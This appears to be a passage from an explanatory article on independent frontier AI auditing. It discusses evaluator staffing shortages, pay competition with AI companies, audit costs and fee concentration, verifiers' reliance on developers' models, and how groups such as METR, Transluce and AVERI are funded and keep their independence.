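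METR has six evaluators embedded at Anthropic. Placing six at each of eight frontier developers would take 48 specialists, about as many as METR employed in total on the highest estimate. The field could supply that many, but few would be left to repeat the audits, test public models or inspect other verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want to train academics, including graduate students, as part-time auditors, since many already have the technical skills.

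Higher pay at AI companies makes the shortage worse. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while Anthropic offered many researchers more than $300,000, not counting shares. A verifier may therefore spend two years training someone who then leaves to work for the company it checks. Brundage and colleagues want the overseer to be a non-profit outside government partly so that it can pay more than the government does.

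Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could stop a small start-up from launching a product. If the law demands more audits than the profession can do well, some audit firms will do poor ones. Lawmakers should therefore find out how many competent verifiers exist before they set a deadline.

Having few clients also weakens a verifier's independence. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audits only five frontier developers earns an average of 20% of its fees from each, so it would exceed either limit. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that verifiers could take on other kinds of work. An audit firm that also checked hiring tools and medical software could more easily afford to lose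 a frontier client.

Even verifiers that charge nothing depend on developers for access to the next model, and a developer can give that access to a friendlier organisation instead. Many verifiers also use developers' models to grade answers and search logs. A verifier that relied on such a model could lose its main tool during a dispute with the developer. The model might also share a blind spot with the system it was checking. The verifier can reduce both risks by paying for its own access and repeating important analyses with a competitor's model, or with one it can run on its own computers. Confidential logs may have to stay on the developer's servers, though, in which case the developer would have to install the other model there.

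### Who funds today's evaluators

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations generally rely on both philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. Philanthropy removes the client's direct control over the fee, but much of AI safety funding comes from people who work for AI companies or have invested in them.

Transluce got 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. To protect its independence, it discloses this funding and takes no money from the companies themselves. These donors may well want stricter scrutiny of their employers, but many also own shares that could lose value after a damaging report. If they stopped giving, Transluce would have to dismiss staff.

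AVERI, the non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to support 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, stands to gain if insurers start to require audits. This is relevant to AVERI's recommendation that governments clarify insurance cover for AI, though it does not make AVERI's proposals wrong.

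METR has to police itself, and it takes sensible precautions. It accepts no payment from the developers it evaluates and discloses favours and conflicts of interest, as it did in its November assessment of Anthropic.

Evaluators could be more independent if employees of AI companies gave to a common foundation that supports several evaluators and does not tell them who gave what. The evaluators would then have no particular donor to please, but they would still have to worry about total donations falling if they displeased a company where many donors worked. To guard against that, the foundation could hold a year's running costs in reserve for each evaluator.
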